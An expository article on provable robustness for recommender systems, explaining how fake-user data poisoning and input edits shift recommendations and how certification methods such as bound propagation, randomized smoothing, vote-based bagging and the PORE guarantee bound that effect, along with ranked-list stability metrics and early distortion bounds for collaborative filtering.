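# Formal robustness guarantees and verification for recommendation models

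## Recommendation models, the ways they can be disturbed, and what a guarantee is

A recommender system is software that picks, from a catalogue too large to browse, the few items a person is most likely to want. Online shops, video services, news sites and job boards use them. Most of these systems learn from records of what people rated, clicked or bought. Anyone who opens an account can add to these records, and some people exploit this. *Robust Recommender System*, a survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), cites press reports of a trade in fake YouTube views and of false online reviews that could affect £23 billion of spending in Britain.

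A formal robustness guarantee is a proof that no change within a stated limit (such as ten fake accounts or five altered words in a product description) can move the recommendations by more than a stated amount. Many of the proof techniques come from research on classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed set. That research mostly concerns images.

### From a rating matrix to a list

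A rating matrix for four people and five films has a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating from 1 to 5 in each filled cell.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | – | – | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Chloe | 1 | – | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Ana has not rated C or D. A nearest-neighbour method finds the users whose past ratings most resemble hers and averages their ratings of each film. On the films they have both rated, Ana's and Dev's ratings differ by a third of a point on average. The average difference is half a point for Ben and three and a half points for Chloe. With Dev and Ben as the two neighbours, the predicted rating is 4.5 for C and 1.5 for D. The system sorts the films Ana has not seen by predicted rating and shows her the first N, which are her top-N list. With N = 1, she gets film C.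 This method is a form of collaborative filtering, which predicts one user's taste from other users' behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues describe the general task as learning a function that predicts a user's rating of an item, with as little total error as possible on the filled cells. Matrix factorization does this by giving each user and item a short vector of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. If Ana's vector is (2, 1) and film C's is (2, 0.5), the prediction is again 4.5.

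Graph-based models treat users and items as nodes and each recorded interaction as an edge. They update each node's vector by mixing in its neighbours' vectors, so after a few rounds Ana's vector partly depends on users who have no films in common with her.

Sequential models take a user's interactions in order and predict the next one, often with the kind of neural network that language models use. For example, they can recommend sleeping bags to someone who has just bought a tent, even if that person was buying unrelated things last year.

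Content-based models take an item's title, description or picture as input. They can therefore rank a cold item, one with no recorded interactions, which a model cannot do from ratings alone. But whoever writes the description supplies part of the model's input.

### Fake users, edited inputs and distribution shift

Suppose someone wants Ana to see film D. They open two accounts, copy her ratings of A, B and E, and give D a 5 and C a 1. The two accounts match Ana perfectly, so they replace Dev and Ben as her neighbours. Her predicted ratings become 5 for D and 1 for C, and her one-film list changes from C to D, even though nobody touched her account. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to the same property that makes collaborative filtering work, namely that anyone's actions can affect anyone else's recommendations.

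This is data poisoning, in which the attacker changes the data the system is trained on. Real attackers rarely see individual users' ratings, and Cheng and colleagues describe cruder attacks that need only average ratings. In the "average attack", each fake user gives the target item the highest or lowest possible score and, to look ordinary, rates a set of filler items with scores drawn around each item's mean. The attacker chooses how many fake users to add, which items to target and which fillers to use. A targeted attack raises or lowers the exposure of chosen items, while an untargeted one tries to make everyone's recommendations worse.

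An attacker can also change the input to a finished model instead of interfering with its training. For example, a seller might rewrite a product description, or malware might add clicks to a user's history. The model's parameters stay the same, but it ranks the altered input differently. Zhang and colleagues leave this case out of their survey, arguing that some recommenders, including collaborative filtering, cannot handle new users or items until someone updates the model. That is fair for plain matrix factorization, but much less so for sequential and content-based models, which accept new input with every request. The two kinds of attack also overlap in practice, since a description that a seller edits today may be in the training data next month.

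Distribution shift, which needs no attacker, occurs when the data a model meets in use differ from the data it learned from. For example, a model trained on December's purchases may serve customers in July, or the catalogue or customers' tastes may change. Natural noise is instead present in the training data from the start. Zhang and colleagues give accidental clicks and presents bought for other people as examples. For a proof, the practical difference between disturbances is how one states the limit. One can count accounts for fake users, and count words or measure pixels for edits. For distribution shift, one has to say how far apart two probability distributions may lie, which is harder to picture and much harder to check.

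### When a classifier is robust

A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Neural networks that do this well on ordinary images fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person notices nothing but the network's label changes. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness for neural networks, state the condition that rules them out. For an input x₀ with true label y₀ and a distance ε, every input within ε of x₀ must also get the label y₀. Distance may mean the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the straight-line distance over all pixels (the ℓ2 norm). One can check the condition by minimising the margin, which is the score of y₀ minus the score of another label, over all inputs in this region. If the smallest margin is above zero for every other label, the region contains no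 adversarial examples.

A solver can determine exactly whether a robustness guarantee holds. Many of the networks in question alternate weighted sums with the ReLU operation, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each ReLU has two cases, both linear, so the whole network can be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". General-purpose logic solvers (SMT solvers) can process this form, but only for networks with hundreds of neurons, according to Li and colleagues. Mixed-integer linear programming, which marks each case with a variable that must be a whole number, can handle larger networks. The obstacle is the number of combinations, which can double with every ReLU whose case is not yet settled. Exact verification is NP-complete, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

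Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and computes the range of each neuron, layer by layer. Say a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest value pairs the smallest a with the largest b, which gives 0.9, and its highest value is 1.9. This takes four matrix-vector products per layer, about as much computation as running the network. But interval arithmetic doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. If two neurons both copy a and the next one subtracts them, the answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This looseness builds up with depth until the final bounds are useless, unless the network's training penalised loose bounds. Tighter versions propagate linear expressions instead of intervals, which preserves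 some of the dependence.

When bound propagation fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable or the bounds may be too loose. The best tools therefore combine bound propagation with case splitting. In branch-and-bound, the verifier computes quick bounds and, if they are inconclusive, picks one ReLU, splits the problem into its active and inactive cases, and bounds each again. According to Li and colleagues, as of 2023 this method could handle about 100,000 neurons within several minutes for networks trained to be easy to certify, and about 10,000 neurons in roughly six layers for other networks.

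*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier built on linear bounds, in first place. The benchmarks include an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of those problems let the attacker change only one pixel. The two vision transformers have two and three layers, and the permitted change is 1/255 per pixel. The size of the region of permitted inputs therefore matters as much as the parameter count in judging what a verifier can do. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which shows how seriously the field takes false proofs.

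### Smoothing with random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one, g. To label x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x many times, run f on each noisy copy, and output the label that comes up most often. If the top label A has probability at least p_A under the noise, and every other label has probability at most p_B, then g keeps the label A for every input within ℓ2 distance

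R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R comes to 0.64. At 0.99 and 0.01 it rises to 1.16. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel over its whole range, or a hundred pixels by 25 steps out of 255.

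The proof is easiest with two labels. Suppose the attacker adds a shift δ to x, and we know only that f outputs A with probability at least p_A when the noise is centred on x. Among all classifiers with that property, the one that outputs A least often when the noise is centred on x + δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical tests. This worst-case classifier outputs A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. That probability exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because f could be this worst-case classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about f.

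Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it by sampling and use a lower confidence limit. Cohen and colleagues sampled 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories. Their classifier gave the correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49% of the test images. At a radius of 3, this fell to 12%, and the extra noise needed reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 67% to 44%.

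A common shortcut sets p_B to 1 − p_A, so that only one probability has to be estimated. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that this gives no guarantee once p_A falls to one half or below, whereas the full formula still can. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29. However, it requires bounding the probability of every label at the same time, and with many labels the usual correction widens each confidence interval. This is a nuisance with ImageNet's thousand categories and would be worse for a shop with a million products, where no single item is likely to receive half the votes.

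### Voting against poisoned training data

Smoothing can also protect against tampering with the training data. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) treats the whole procedure, including training, as the function f and adds the noise to the training labels. In an experiment on telling handwritten 1s from 7s, an undefended network did worse than guessing once an attacker had flipped 4% of the training labels, while the smoothed classifier kept a proven accuracy of 75%.

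Fake users add rows instead of flipping labels, and the most useful form of randomness against added rows is training on random subsets. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, draw many small random samples from the training set, train one classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. If an attacker alters 100 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a random sample of 100 images misses all the altered ones with probability (1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰, about 85%. The attacker can therefore influence at most about 15% of the votes. At worst, each of those votes moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by twice that share, about 31 percentage points. A label that leads by more than this still wins, whatever the attacker put in the 100 images and whatever algorithm trained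 the classifiers. With 1,000 classifiers, Jia and colleagues certified the correct digit for 91.1% of test images against 100 arbitrary changes, insertions or deletions.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into subsets that do not overlap and train one classifier on each, so that one inserted image can change only one vote. Their guarantee follows from counting votes, whereas Jia's sampling gives bounds that hold with high probability. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) draws the same contrast. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST but only nine on CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs. Voting needs base classifiers that are accurate despite being trained on little data, and photographs are harder to learn from a small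 sample than digits. Voting certificates for recommenders, which sample users, have the same problem.

### Certificates, empirical defences and correct answers

All of these proofs produce certificates, which are bounds that hold for every attack within the stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. An empirical defence has only been tested against particular attacks. The best known is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Most methods for detecting fake accounts in recommenders are also empirical. Cohen and colleagues note that the failure of one attack on such a defence doesn't show that others will fail, and that stronger attacks later broke many of the defences in the literature. Empirical defences can still be good. Li and colleagues describe attacks as giving an overestimate of the true robustness and certificates as giving an underestimate.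 Delattre and colleagues report that the gap between these estimates remains large for randomized smoothing.

A certified output can still be wrong, because a certificate covers only stability. Rosenfeld notes that his method shows no attacker within the budget could have changed the output, so if the output is wrong, "it would have been wrong anyways". The condition in Li and colleagues' survey includes the true label, but a system in use does not have that label and can only check that its output stays the same. Papers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the output is both correct and certified.

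Certified ratio and certified accuracy can be far apart. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a certified ratio of 70.06% and a certified accuracy of 56.08% for randomized smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. On the usual meaning of those terms, about one certified prediction in five was wrong. An extreme case in recommendation is a shop that shows every visitor the same ten items, fixed by hand. It has perfect certificates against any number of fake users, but its recommendations are not personalised.

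A certificate also depends on which data it starts from. Zargarbashi and colleagues observe that a defender receives the input after the attack, so the proof has to go from the altered input to the clean one. If the attack consists of insertions, the defender needs a guarantee about deletions. Similarly, a platform whose rating matrix may already contain fake users needs to know whether removing them would change the recommendations. The number of changes certified can differ considerably between insertions and deletions. With 60,000 training examples, samples of 100 and a lead of 80 percentage points, the formulas of Jia and colleagues certify a prediction against 353 insertions or 957 deletions.

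## What robustness means when the output is a ranked list

A classifier's label either changes under attack or stays the same. A top-N list can change in part, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much that matters. Suppose a film site shows Maya the five films A, B, C, D and E. Someone then adds fake users to promote film X, and after the site retrains its model she sees A, B, C, F and X. Maya actually likes A, E and F. Her predicted ratings might look like this:

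| Film | Does Maya like it? | Clean prediction | Prediction after attack | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| B | no | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 |
| C | no | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| D | no | 4.3 | 4.2 | −0.1 |
| E | yes | 4.2 | 4.1 | −0.1 |
| F | yes | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| X | no | 2.0 | 4.3 | +2.3 |

### Accuracy and stability

*Promoting Recommendations* (O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre, 2002), an early paper on attacks against collaborative filtering, treated robustness as the ability to make good predictions from noisy data. In 2004, the same group distinguished whether recommendations are still accurate after an attack from whether they have stayed the same.

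Precision@N, the share of the list that the user likes, is 2/5 for Maya both before the attack (A and E) and after it (A and F). Recall@N, the share of liked items that made it into the list, stays at 2/3. Both measures are unchanged even though two of her five films were replaced and one of the new films is there only because someone manipulated the recommender.

A third common measure, NDCG@N, gives more credit to liked items near the top. It is the sum of 1/log₂(k + 1) over the ranks k of the liked items in the list, divided by the highest possible sum. Maya's score rises slightly under attack, from 0.65 to 0.67, because F is at rank 4, while E was at rank 5.

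Zhang and colleagues define a robust recommender in terms of performance. If T is the test data, D the training data and Δ a change to the training data, they require

|f_D(T) − f_{D+Δ}(T)| ≤ ε for every Δ within the budget,

where f_D is the model trained on D. In experiments, researchers usually estimate this with the relative change in a metric, |M′ − M|/M. This formula throws away the sign, so it counts Maya's 3% improvement as a 3% deviation. The same thing happens in the survey's own tests on news recommendation. There the accuracy of SASRec, a sequential model, fell from 6.50 to 6.34 under attack, a deviation of 2.46%. With LoRec, a defence that uses a language model's general knowledge to spot fake users, accuracy rose from 6.52 to 6.72. LoRec's deviation is 3.07%, which looks worse. Anyone who wants to know whether an attack did harm should keep the sign.

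The oldest stability measure is prediction shift, the predicted rating after the attack minus the one before, usually averaged over users and items. It suits systems that display predicted ratings, but it is only loosely related to what appears in a list. Film X could have climbed two points, to 4.0, and still missed Maya's top five, while D dropped out after losing a tenth of a point. If every prediction rose by half a point, the average shift would be 0.5 but the list would not change. Early proofs about fake raters, including those in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, bound related quantities called Kullback–Leibler and root-mean-square distortion.

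### Comparing the clean list with the attacked one

The simplest way to compare two lists is to count the items they share. Maya's two five-item lists share three items, so their overlap is 3/5. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in the two lists, which gives 3/7, or 0.43. Both measures ignore order. When the lists are the same length, each measure can be calculated from the other, so the lower Jaccard figure doesn't mean that more has changed.

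Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes order into account by comparing the first d items of the two lists at every depth d, with weights that shrink as d grows:

RBO(L, L′) = (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · |L[1:d] ∩ L′[1:d]| / d.

The usual value of p is 0.9. Maya's two lists agree completely at depths 1, 2 and 3, then by 3/4 at depth 4 and 3/5 at depth 5, which gives an RBO of 0.365. Two identical lists of five would score only 0.410, because the weights add up to 1 only over a very long list. Zhang and colleagues give a version that stops at depth k, and its scores are hard to interpret until they are rescaled. Dividing by 0.410 rescales Maya's score to 0.89. If F and X had instead replaced A and B at the top, the overlap would still be 3/5, but the rescaled RBO would be 0.25.

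Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, turned these similarities into a score for a whole system. They train one model on the original data and another on altered data, compare the two lists for each test interaction, and average:

RLS = (1/|T|) · Σ_k sim(R_k, R′_k),

where R_k and R′_k are the two lists for test interaction k, and sim is either RBO or the Jaccard similarity of the top ten. Despite the name, a higher Rank List Sensitivity means a more stable model.

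The experiment used four sequential models and four datasets. It deleted just one random interaction from the training data and retrained with the same random seed and starting parameters, so without the deletion the original and retrained models would have been identical. The RBO scores between their ranked lists were mostly between 0.75 and 0.95 and sometimes fell below 0.6, but accuracy hardly changed. For one model, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the item the user chose next) went from 0.8250 to 0.8241.

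Oh and colleagues give two reasons why ranked lists are unstable. A slightly different parameter update early in training changes all the later updates, and training rewards the model for putting the user's next item near the top but hardly constrains the order of the other items. The second reason suggests that some of this instability is harmless, since the model may be swapping items that suit the user about equally well. They reply that instability matters when the recommendation is a drug or a treatment, and that one should prefer the more stable of two equally accurate models. That seems right, though it doesn't show that every unstable list is bad.

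The RBO figures from Oh and colleagues also need some caution. They say that two randomly shuffled lists score about 0.5, but the formula with p = 0.9 gives about 0.01 for lists of 1,000 items, because two random orderings share, on average, d/1,000 of their first d items. Weighting all depths equally would give 0.5. If the experiments used such weights, much of the measured change could lie hundreds of places below anything a user sees. Oh and colleagues also report similar drops in top-ten Jaccard similarity, which does not have this problem.

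### Exposure gained by a target item

The person who promoted X doesn't care what happened to D and E, so the natural measure for a targeted attack is exposure, the share of genuine users whose top-N list contains the target. The exposure gain is exposure after the attack minus exposure before it. If Maya were the only user, X's exposure would have gone from 0 to 1.

List overlap can almost entirely miss a targeted attack that promotes one item. If the attacker gets that item into last place on every user's ten-item list, the attack has succeeded completely, but overlap is still 9/10 for every user. This matters because, according to Cheng and colleagues, targeted attacks are more common in practice, while researchers often use untargeted ones to evaluate a model's robustness.

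Zhang and colleagues describe a more general version, the change in any ranking metric computed for the target item alone. Some papers report only the value after the attack, because experimenters usually pick unpopular targets, whose value before the attack is close to zero. This doesn't work for targets that were already popular, or for demotion attacks, whose effect can only be judged against the value before the attack.

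On real data, these definitions can rank the same defence differently. In the survey's experiment with SASRec, the fake users rated popular items highly along with the target, which makes them resemble many real users. Adding an adversarial training method called ADVTrain reduced the deviation in accuracy from 2.46% to 0.47%. It also improved stability, raising the share of users whose first item after the attack had already been in their top 50 before it from 61% to 71%. But the change in the target items' NDCG, which measures how far the attack promoted them, was 0.104 with the defence and 0.083 without it, so a platform worried about paid promotion would have done better without ADVTrain. The accuracy difference is within the spread between repeated runs, while the NDCG difference is far outside it.

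### A guaranteed number of surviving items

All of these measures describe the effect of one particular attack. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, define a guarantee for top-N lists that covers every attack within a budget. Let M be the clean rating matrix and 𝓛(M, e) the set of all matrices that an attacker can produce by adding at most e rows to it. The new rows may contain any ratings whatsoever, and the genuine users' rows stay as they were. Pick a reference set of items I_u for user u. A recommendation algorithm 𝒜 is (e, r)-provably robust for u if

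min over M′ in 𝓛(M, e) of |I_u ∩ 𝒜(M′, u)| ≥ r.

If an attacker adds at most e fake users, at least r items from the reference set stay in the list, and r is called the certified intersection size. The definition allows for an attacker who knows every genuine user's ratings, the algorithm and its parameters. It doesn't specify how to find r. Jia and colleagues do so by training many models on random subsets of users and combining their votes.

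What r measures depends on the reference set I_u. If I_u is Maya's clean list, r measures stability. A value of 3 for e = 10 means that ten fake users cannot replace more than two of her five films, whatever they rate. Which films remain may depend on the attack. If I_u is the set of films she likes (A, E and F), r measures accuracy, and a value of 1 means that at least one film she likes will be on the list under any such attack.

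The attack in the example left three films from the clean list and two that she likes, so r cannot exceed 3 in the first case or 2 in the second. Another attack with the same number of accounts might do more damage.

A stability certificate often implies little about accuracy. If the clean list contains h liked items and at least r of its N items remain after an attack, then at least h + r − N liked items remain. For Maya, h is 2 and N is 5, so r = 3 guarantees no liked films, r = 4 guarantees one, and r = 5 guarantees both. An accuracy guarantee also implies little about stability, because an attacker who leaves both liked films in the list could still fill the other three places with anything. One therefore computes r separately for each reference set.

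The definition can also express protection against promotion, although Jia and colleagues present their method as a defence against untargeted attacks. If the reference set is the whole catalogue except item X, and r is required to equal N, then all N places always go to other items and X cannot enter the list.

With liked items as the reference set, r gives lower bounds on the usual accuracy measures. Write E_u for the set of liked items. At least r of the N recommended items are liked, so Precision@N is at least r/N. At least r of the |E_u| liked items appear in the list, so Recall@N is at least r/|E_u|. F1@N is the harmonic mean of the two, and

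2 · (r/N) · (r/|E_u|) / (r/N + r/|E_u|) = 2r / (N + |E_u|).

Precision, recall and F1 all increase with r, and N and |E_u| do not depend on the attack, so the attack that leaves the fewest liked items in the list minimizes all three. If Maya's certified r is 1, her certified precision, recall and F1 are 1/5, 1/3 and 1/4, compared with 2/5, 2/3 and 1/2 without an attack.

Nobody knows exactly what a user likes, so Jia and colleagues train on 75% of each user's ratings and treat the other items the user rated as the liked ones. By this definition, a film that someone gave one star can count as liked, and recommending a film they would love but never rated counts as a miss. The size of the test set also limits recall. In MovieLens-100k, a standard set of about 100,000 film ratings, the average user rated 106 films, which leaves about 26 for testing. A list of ten can contain at most 10 of these,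 so recall for such a user cannot exceed about 0.38 even with no attack. It is therefore fairer to compare a certified recall with the clean recall, measured without an attack, than with 1.

### Where the comparison with classification breaks down

When N = 1 and the clean recommendation is the only reference item, r = 1 means that the output cannot change, which is the condition for a stable classifier. Jia and colleagues used this parallel to build a baseline from the bagging certificate that Jia, Cao and Gong had proved for classifiers. They treated each user as a test input and each item as a label, and had each model in the vote recommend one item. The parallel is less exact for longer lists.

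A photograph in a classification benchmark has one right label, so the output is wrong if any other label scores higher. In recommendation, a user likes many items, and these compete with everything else for N places. To leave Maya with fewer than three films from her clean list, an attacker has to get three outside films into her top five at once. Promoting three films is generally harder than promoting one, since each model in a voting ensemble also has only a few places to fill. A proof that assumes every outside film could receive all the votes the attacker changes will therefore understate r.

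Maya, the person asking for recommendations, has her ratings in the training matrix, whereas the photograph is normally absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues call this setting transductive and point out that users and items depend on one another in ways that separate images do not. Maya's presence in the training data causes a problem when models trained on random samples of users vote on what to recommend. If a sample leaves her out, many algorithms cannot recommend anything to her, so Jia and colleagues count that model's list as empty. With samples of 200 from the 943 users of MovieLens-100k, she would be in only 21% of them, and no item could get a larger share of the votes than that.

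The form of the attack differs as well. An adversarial image has to look like the original, which a limit on distance roughly ensures, but a fake user has no original to resemble. An account that gives five stars to all 1,682 films in MovieLens-100k lies at a straight-line distance of 205 from an empty row. That is enormous compared with the distances in image certificates, but it is still one account. Counting accounts makes sense because opening and maintaining them takes the attacker effort. Fake users in empirical work tend to rate fewer items, and Cheng and colleagues say that attackers usually set the number of filler items to the dataset's average. A certificate for arbitrary rows covers these attacks, but it also has to cover absurd ones that a simple filter would catch, which lowers r.

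The significance of a fake-account budget also depends on the size of the platform. Ten fake users are about 1% of the users in MovieLens-100k but only one in a million on a site with ten million users, where an attacker who can open ten accounts can probably open a thousand.

### Worst case or average, one user or all of them

Oh and colleagues also looked for single changes that do much more damage than a random one. Their method, CASPER, links each interaction to the same user's next interaction and to the next interaction with the same item. It then alters the interaction that leads to the most others through these links. Many models process interactions in chronological order, so an early change should influence more of the training.

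On Foursquare, a dataset of check-ins at places, the model LatentCross had the highest RBO of the four models after a random deletion (0.93) but the lowest after the deletion CASPER chose (0.67). Choosing a model by its average stability would therefore have meant choosing the one most vulnerable to a deliberate change.

CASPER does not find the true worst case either. For another model, JODIE, an older attack that Oh and colleagues adapted as a baseline lowered the RBO to 0.72, while CASPER lowered it only to 0.79. No search of this kind can rule out a worse change, and retraining once for every possible change would take far too much computation. These limits are a strong reason to use a worst-case definition when the data may contain deliberate attacks.

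There is also a good argument for average-case definitions, because misclicks and recording errors occur without regard to how much damage they do. A random error is very unlikely to hit the single most harmful interaction among the more than 170,000 in the Foursquare training data, and a model designed around that event may give up accuracy for nothing. Worst-case stability has another drawback, which is that the guarantee covers every possible row of ratings, including honest ones. If no ten new accounts can replace more than two films in Maya's list, then the next ten genuine users can't either, however much their ratings might help her. A platform that wants to learn quickly from new users therefore cannot have a very high r for the clean list. The conflict is smaller when the reference set is what users like, because the list may then change as long as it remains good.

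Robustness can also be measured for each user or averaged across the system. An average can hide changes that cancel out. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two users and lists of three items, in which the first user goes from one good recommendation to two and the second from two to one, so their average hit rate stays the same. The system's average is therefore of little use to a patient who receives a treatment recommendation. Real attacks may also harm some users more than others. Oh and colleagues found that changes chosen by CASPER disturbed the top-ten lists of LatentCross most for users whose recommendations were already inaccurate.

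System-wide measures suit the people who run a platform and the people who attack it, because a seller of fake views earns money from total exposure. The certified averages in *PORE* fall between per-user and system-wide measures. Jia and colleagues find the worst attack for each user separately and then average the results over all genuine users, but a real attacker has to choose one set of fake ratings for everybody. Suppose that a single fake account can remove one liked film from the list of either a horror fan or a fan of musicals, but not both, and that each list has a precision of 2/5 without an attack. Each user's certified precision is then 1/5, so the certified average is also 1/5. Any actual attack leaves one of them at 2/5, so the true average cannot fall below 3/10. The certified average is a valid lower bound for the system, but it can be well below the lowest average an attacker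 could achieve.

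## Early bounds on the influence of fake raters

More than a decade before *PORE*, three research groups proved limits on how much fake raters can influence a recommender. Their bounds cover predicted ratings or the number of bad recommendations a user receives, not the contents of a particular list. Each group's system learns whom to trust from the user's own feedback.

According to *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009), the only earlier theory of how manipulation affects collaborative filtering algorithms came from O'Mahony's group in 2004. That analysis assumed that everyone rates every product and that fake users behave like honest ones except on a single product. Yan and Van Roy let fake users enter any ratings and assume they have full knowledge of the algorithm and the honest data.

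### Measuring distortion

Ratings in this model lie between 0 and 1. For each item, the algorithm assigns a probability to every possible rating, using the training data and the user's ratings so far. The training data consist of honest accounts Y and manipulated accounts Z, and r is the manipulated share.

To measure the damage, imagine a user who works through the catalogue in some order and rates each item. The user's ratings are random draws from the clean probabilities, meaning those the algorithm would give if it had trained on Y alone. At each item, one compares the clean probabilities p with the probabilities q that the algorithm gives after training on Y and Z together. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

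D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(u) · ln(p(u)/q(u)),

where the sum runs over all possible ratings u. It is zero when p and q agree, and it becomes large when q gives a very low probability to ratings that are common under p. If the clean chance that Ana likes a film is 80% and the fake accounts lower it to 70%, the divergence is 0.026.

KL distortion is the expected divergence, averaged over the first n items the user rates. Root-mean-square (RMS) distortion uses the predicted ratings themselves. One squares the difference between the clean and attacked predictions, averages over the same n items and takes the square root. For Ana's one film it is 0.1. Unlike the average prediction shift, neither measure lets increases and decreases cancel out. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality links them:

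RMS distortion ≤ √(KL distortion / 2).

### Why linear algorithms recover

The main theorem in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* concerns linear algorithms. Write P_Y for the probability distribution that an algorithm learns from Y over complete sets of ratings, with one rating for every item in the catalogue. The algorithm is linear if training on all the data gives the weighted average of what it would learn from each part:

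P_(Y,Z) = (1 − r) · P_Y + r · P_Z.

Kernel density estimation has this property. It gives each training account its own distribution, centred on the ratings that account entered, and averages these distributions. Yan and Van Roy show that every linear algorithm has this form.

Suppose there is one honest account, which likes every film, and one fake account, which dislikes every film. Each account's distribution assigns probability 0.9 to the opinion the account recorded. A new user's predicted chance of liking a film is 0.5 at first, compared with 0.9 without the fake account. Once the user has liked one film, Bayes' rule gives the honest account a weight of 0.9, and the prediction for the next film is 0.82. After a second liked film, the prediction rises to 0.89.

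The theorem states that for every linear algorithm and every set of manipulated accounts,

KL distortion ≤ (1/n) · ln(1/(1 − r)).

The proof begins with the chain rule for KL divergence, which implies that the expected divergences for the separate items, summed over the whole catalogue, equal the divergence between P_Y and P_(Y,Z). No term is negative, so the sum over the first n items is at most this total. By linearity, P_(Y,Z) gives every set of ratings at least (1 − r) times the probability that P_Y gives it, so the ratio of P_Y's probability to P_(Y,Z)'s is at most 1/(1 − r). The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most ln(1/(1 − r)). Dividing by n gives the theorem.

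Attackers can inflict a total distortion of at most ln(1 + F/H) on each user, where F is the number of fake accounts and H is the number of honest ones. Multiplying the number of fake accounts by ten therefore raises this limit by at most 2.3.

If 10% of accounts are fake and the user has rated 21 items, the KL distortion is at most 0.0050 and the RMS distortion is at most 0.050, or a fifth of a star on a scale of one to five stars. If half the accounts are fake, the RMS bound is about 0.13, or half a star, after 21 ratings and falls to 0.05 after 139.

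Yan and Van Roy also translate the bound into accuracy for a site that predicts only "like" or "dislike". They argue that accuracy cannot fall by more than the RMS distortion, so a site that is right 80% of the time would still be right 75% of the time with r = 0.1 and n = 21. But accuracy can fall by up to twice the RMS distortion, so the theorem guarantees only 70% in this example, and guaranteeing 75% takes 85 ratings. Suppose the clean chance that a user likes a film is 0.6 and an attack lowers it to 0.49. The RMS distortion is 0.11, but the site now predicts "dislike", and its chance of being right falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The proof wrongly treats the attacked prediction as a correct probability based on different evidence.

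### No protection for a single item

The bound is an average over items, so an attacker can promote one film without exceeding it. Suppose half of all accounts are fake. They copy the honest accounts' ratings of every film except X, which they all like. A user's ratings of other films then give no evidence against the fake accounts, which keep half the weight no matter how many films the user has rated. If the estimated chance that the user likes X would be 5% without the fake accounts, the attack raises it to 52.5%. Over 100 films including X, the RMS distortion is less than 0.048, which is within the bound of 0.059.

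The same example shows a problem with Yan and Van Roy's suggestion that a site could ask new users for 21 ratings before recommending anything. The theorem limits the average distortion over those 21 items, but the attack on X may come at the twenty-second item.

Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they cannot guarantee anything about an individual product. They considered measuring the quality of the n items with the highest predictions, which would have been closer to a top-N list, but found this hard to analyse because it is not a convex function of the predictions. They also argue that overall distortion is the better summary because a site does not know how many manipulators it has or what they want. Overall distortion is a reasonable measure for a site that wants to know how far it can trust its predictions in general, but it guarantees nothing for the competitors of film X.

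The bound also assumes that the imaginary user's ratings come from the clean model's own probabilities, so it describes users whom the clean model already predicts well. A user whose tastes no honest account shares may happen to agree with the fake accounts, and further ratings from that user could then increase the fake accounts' weight.

### Algorithms that are linear only with enough data

Few practical algorithms are exactly linear. Yan and Van Roy therefore define asymptotically linear algorithms, which approach the weighted average as the data grow. For these, the probability of exceeding the bound by any fixed margin goes to zero as the number of accounts increases.

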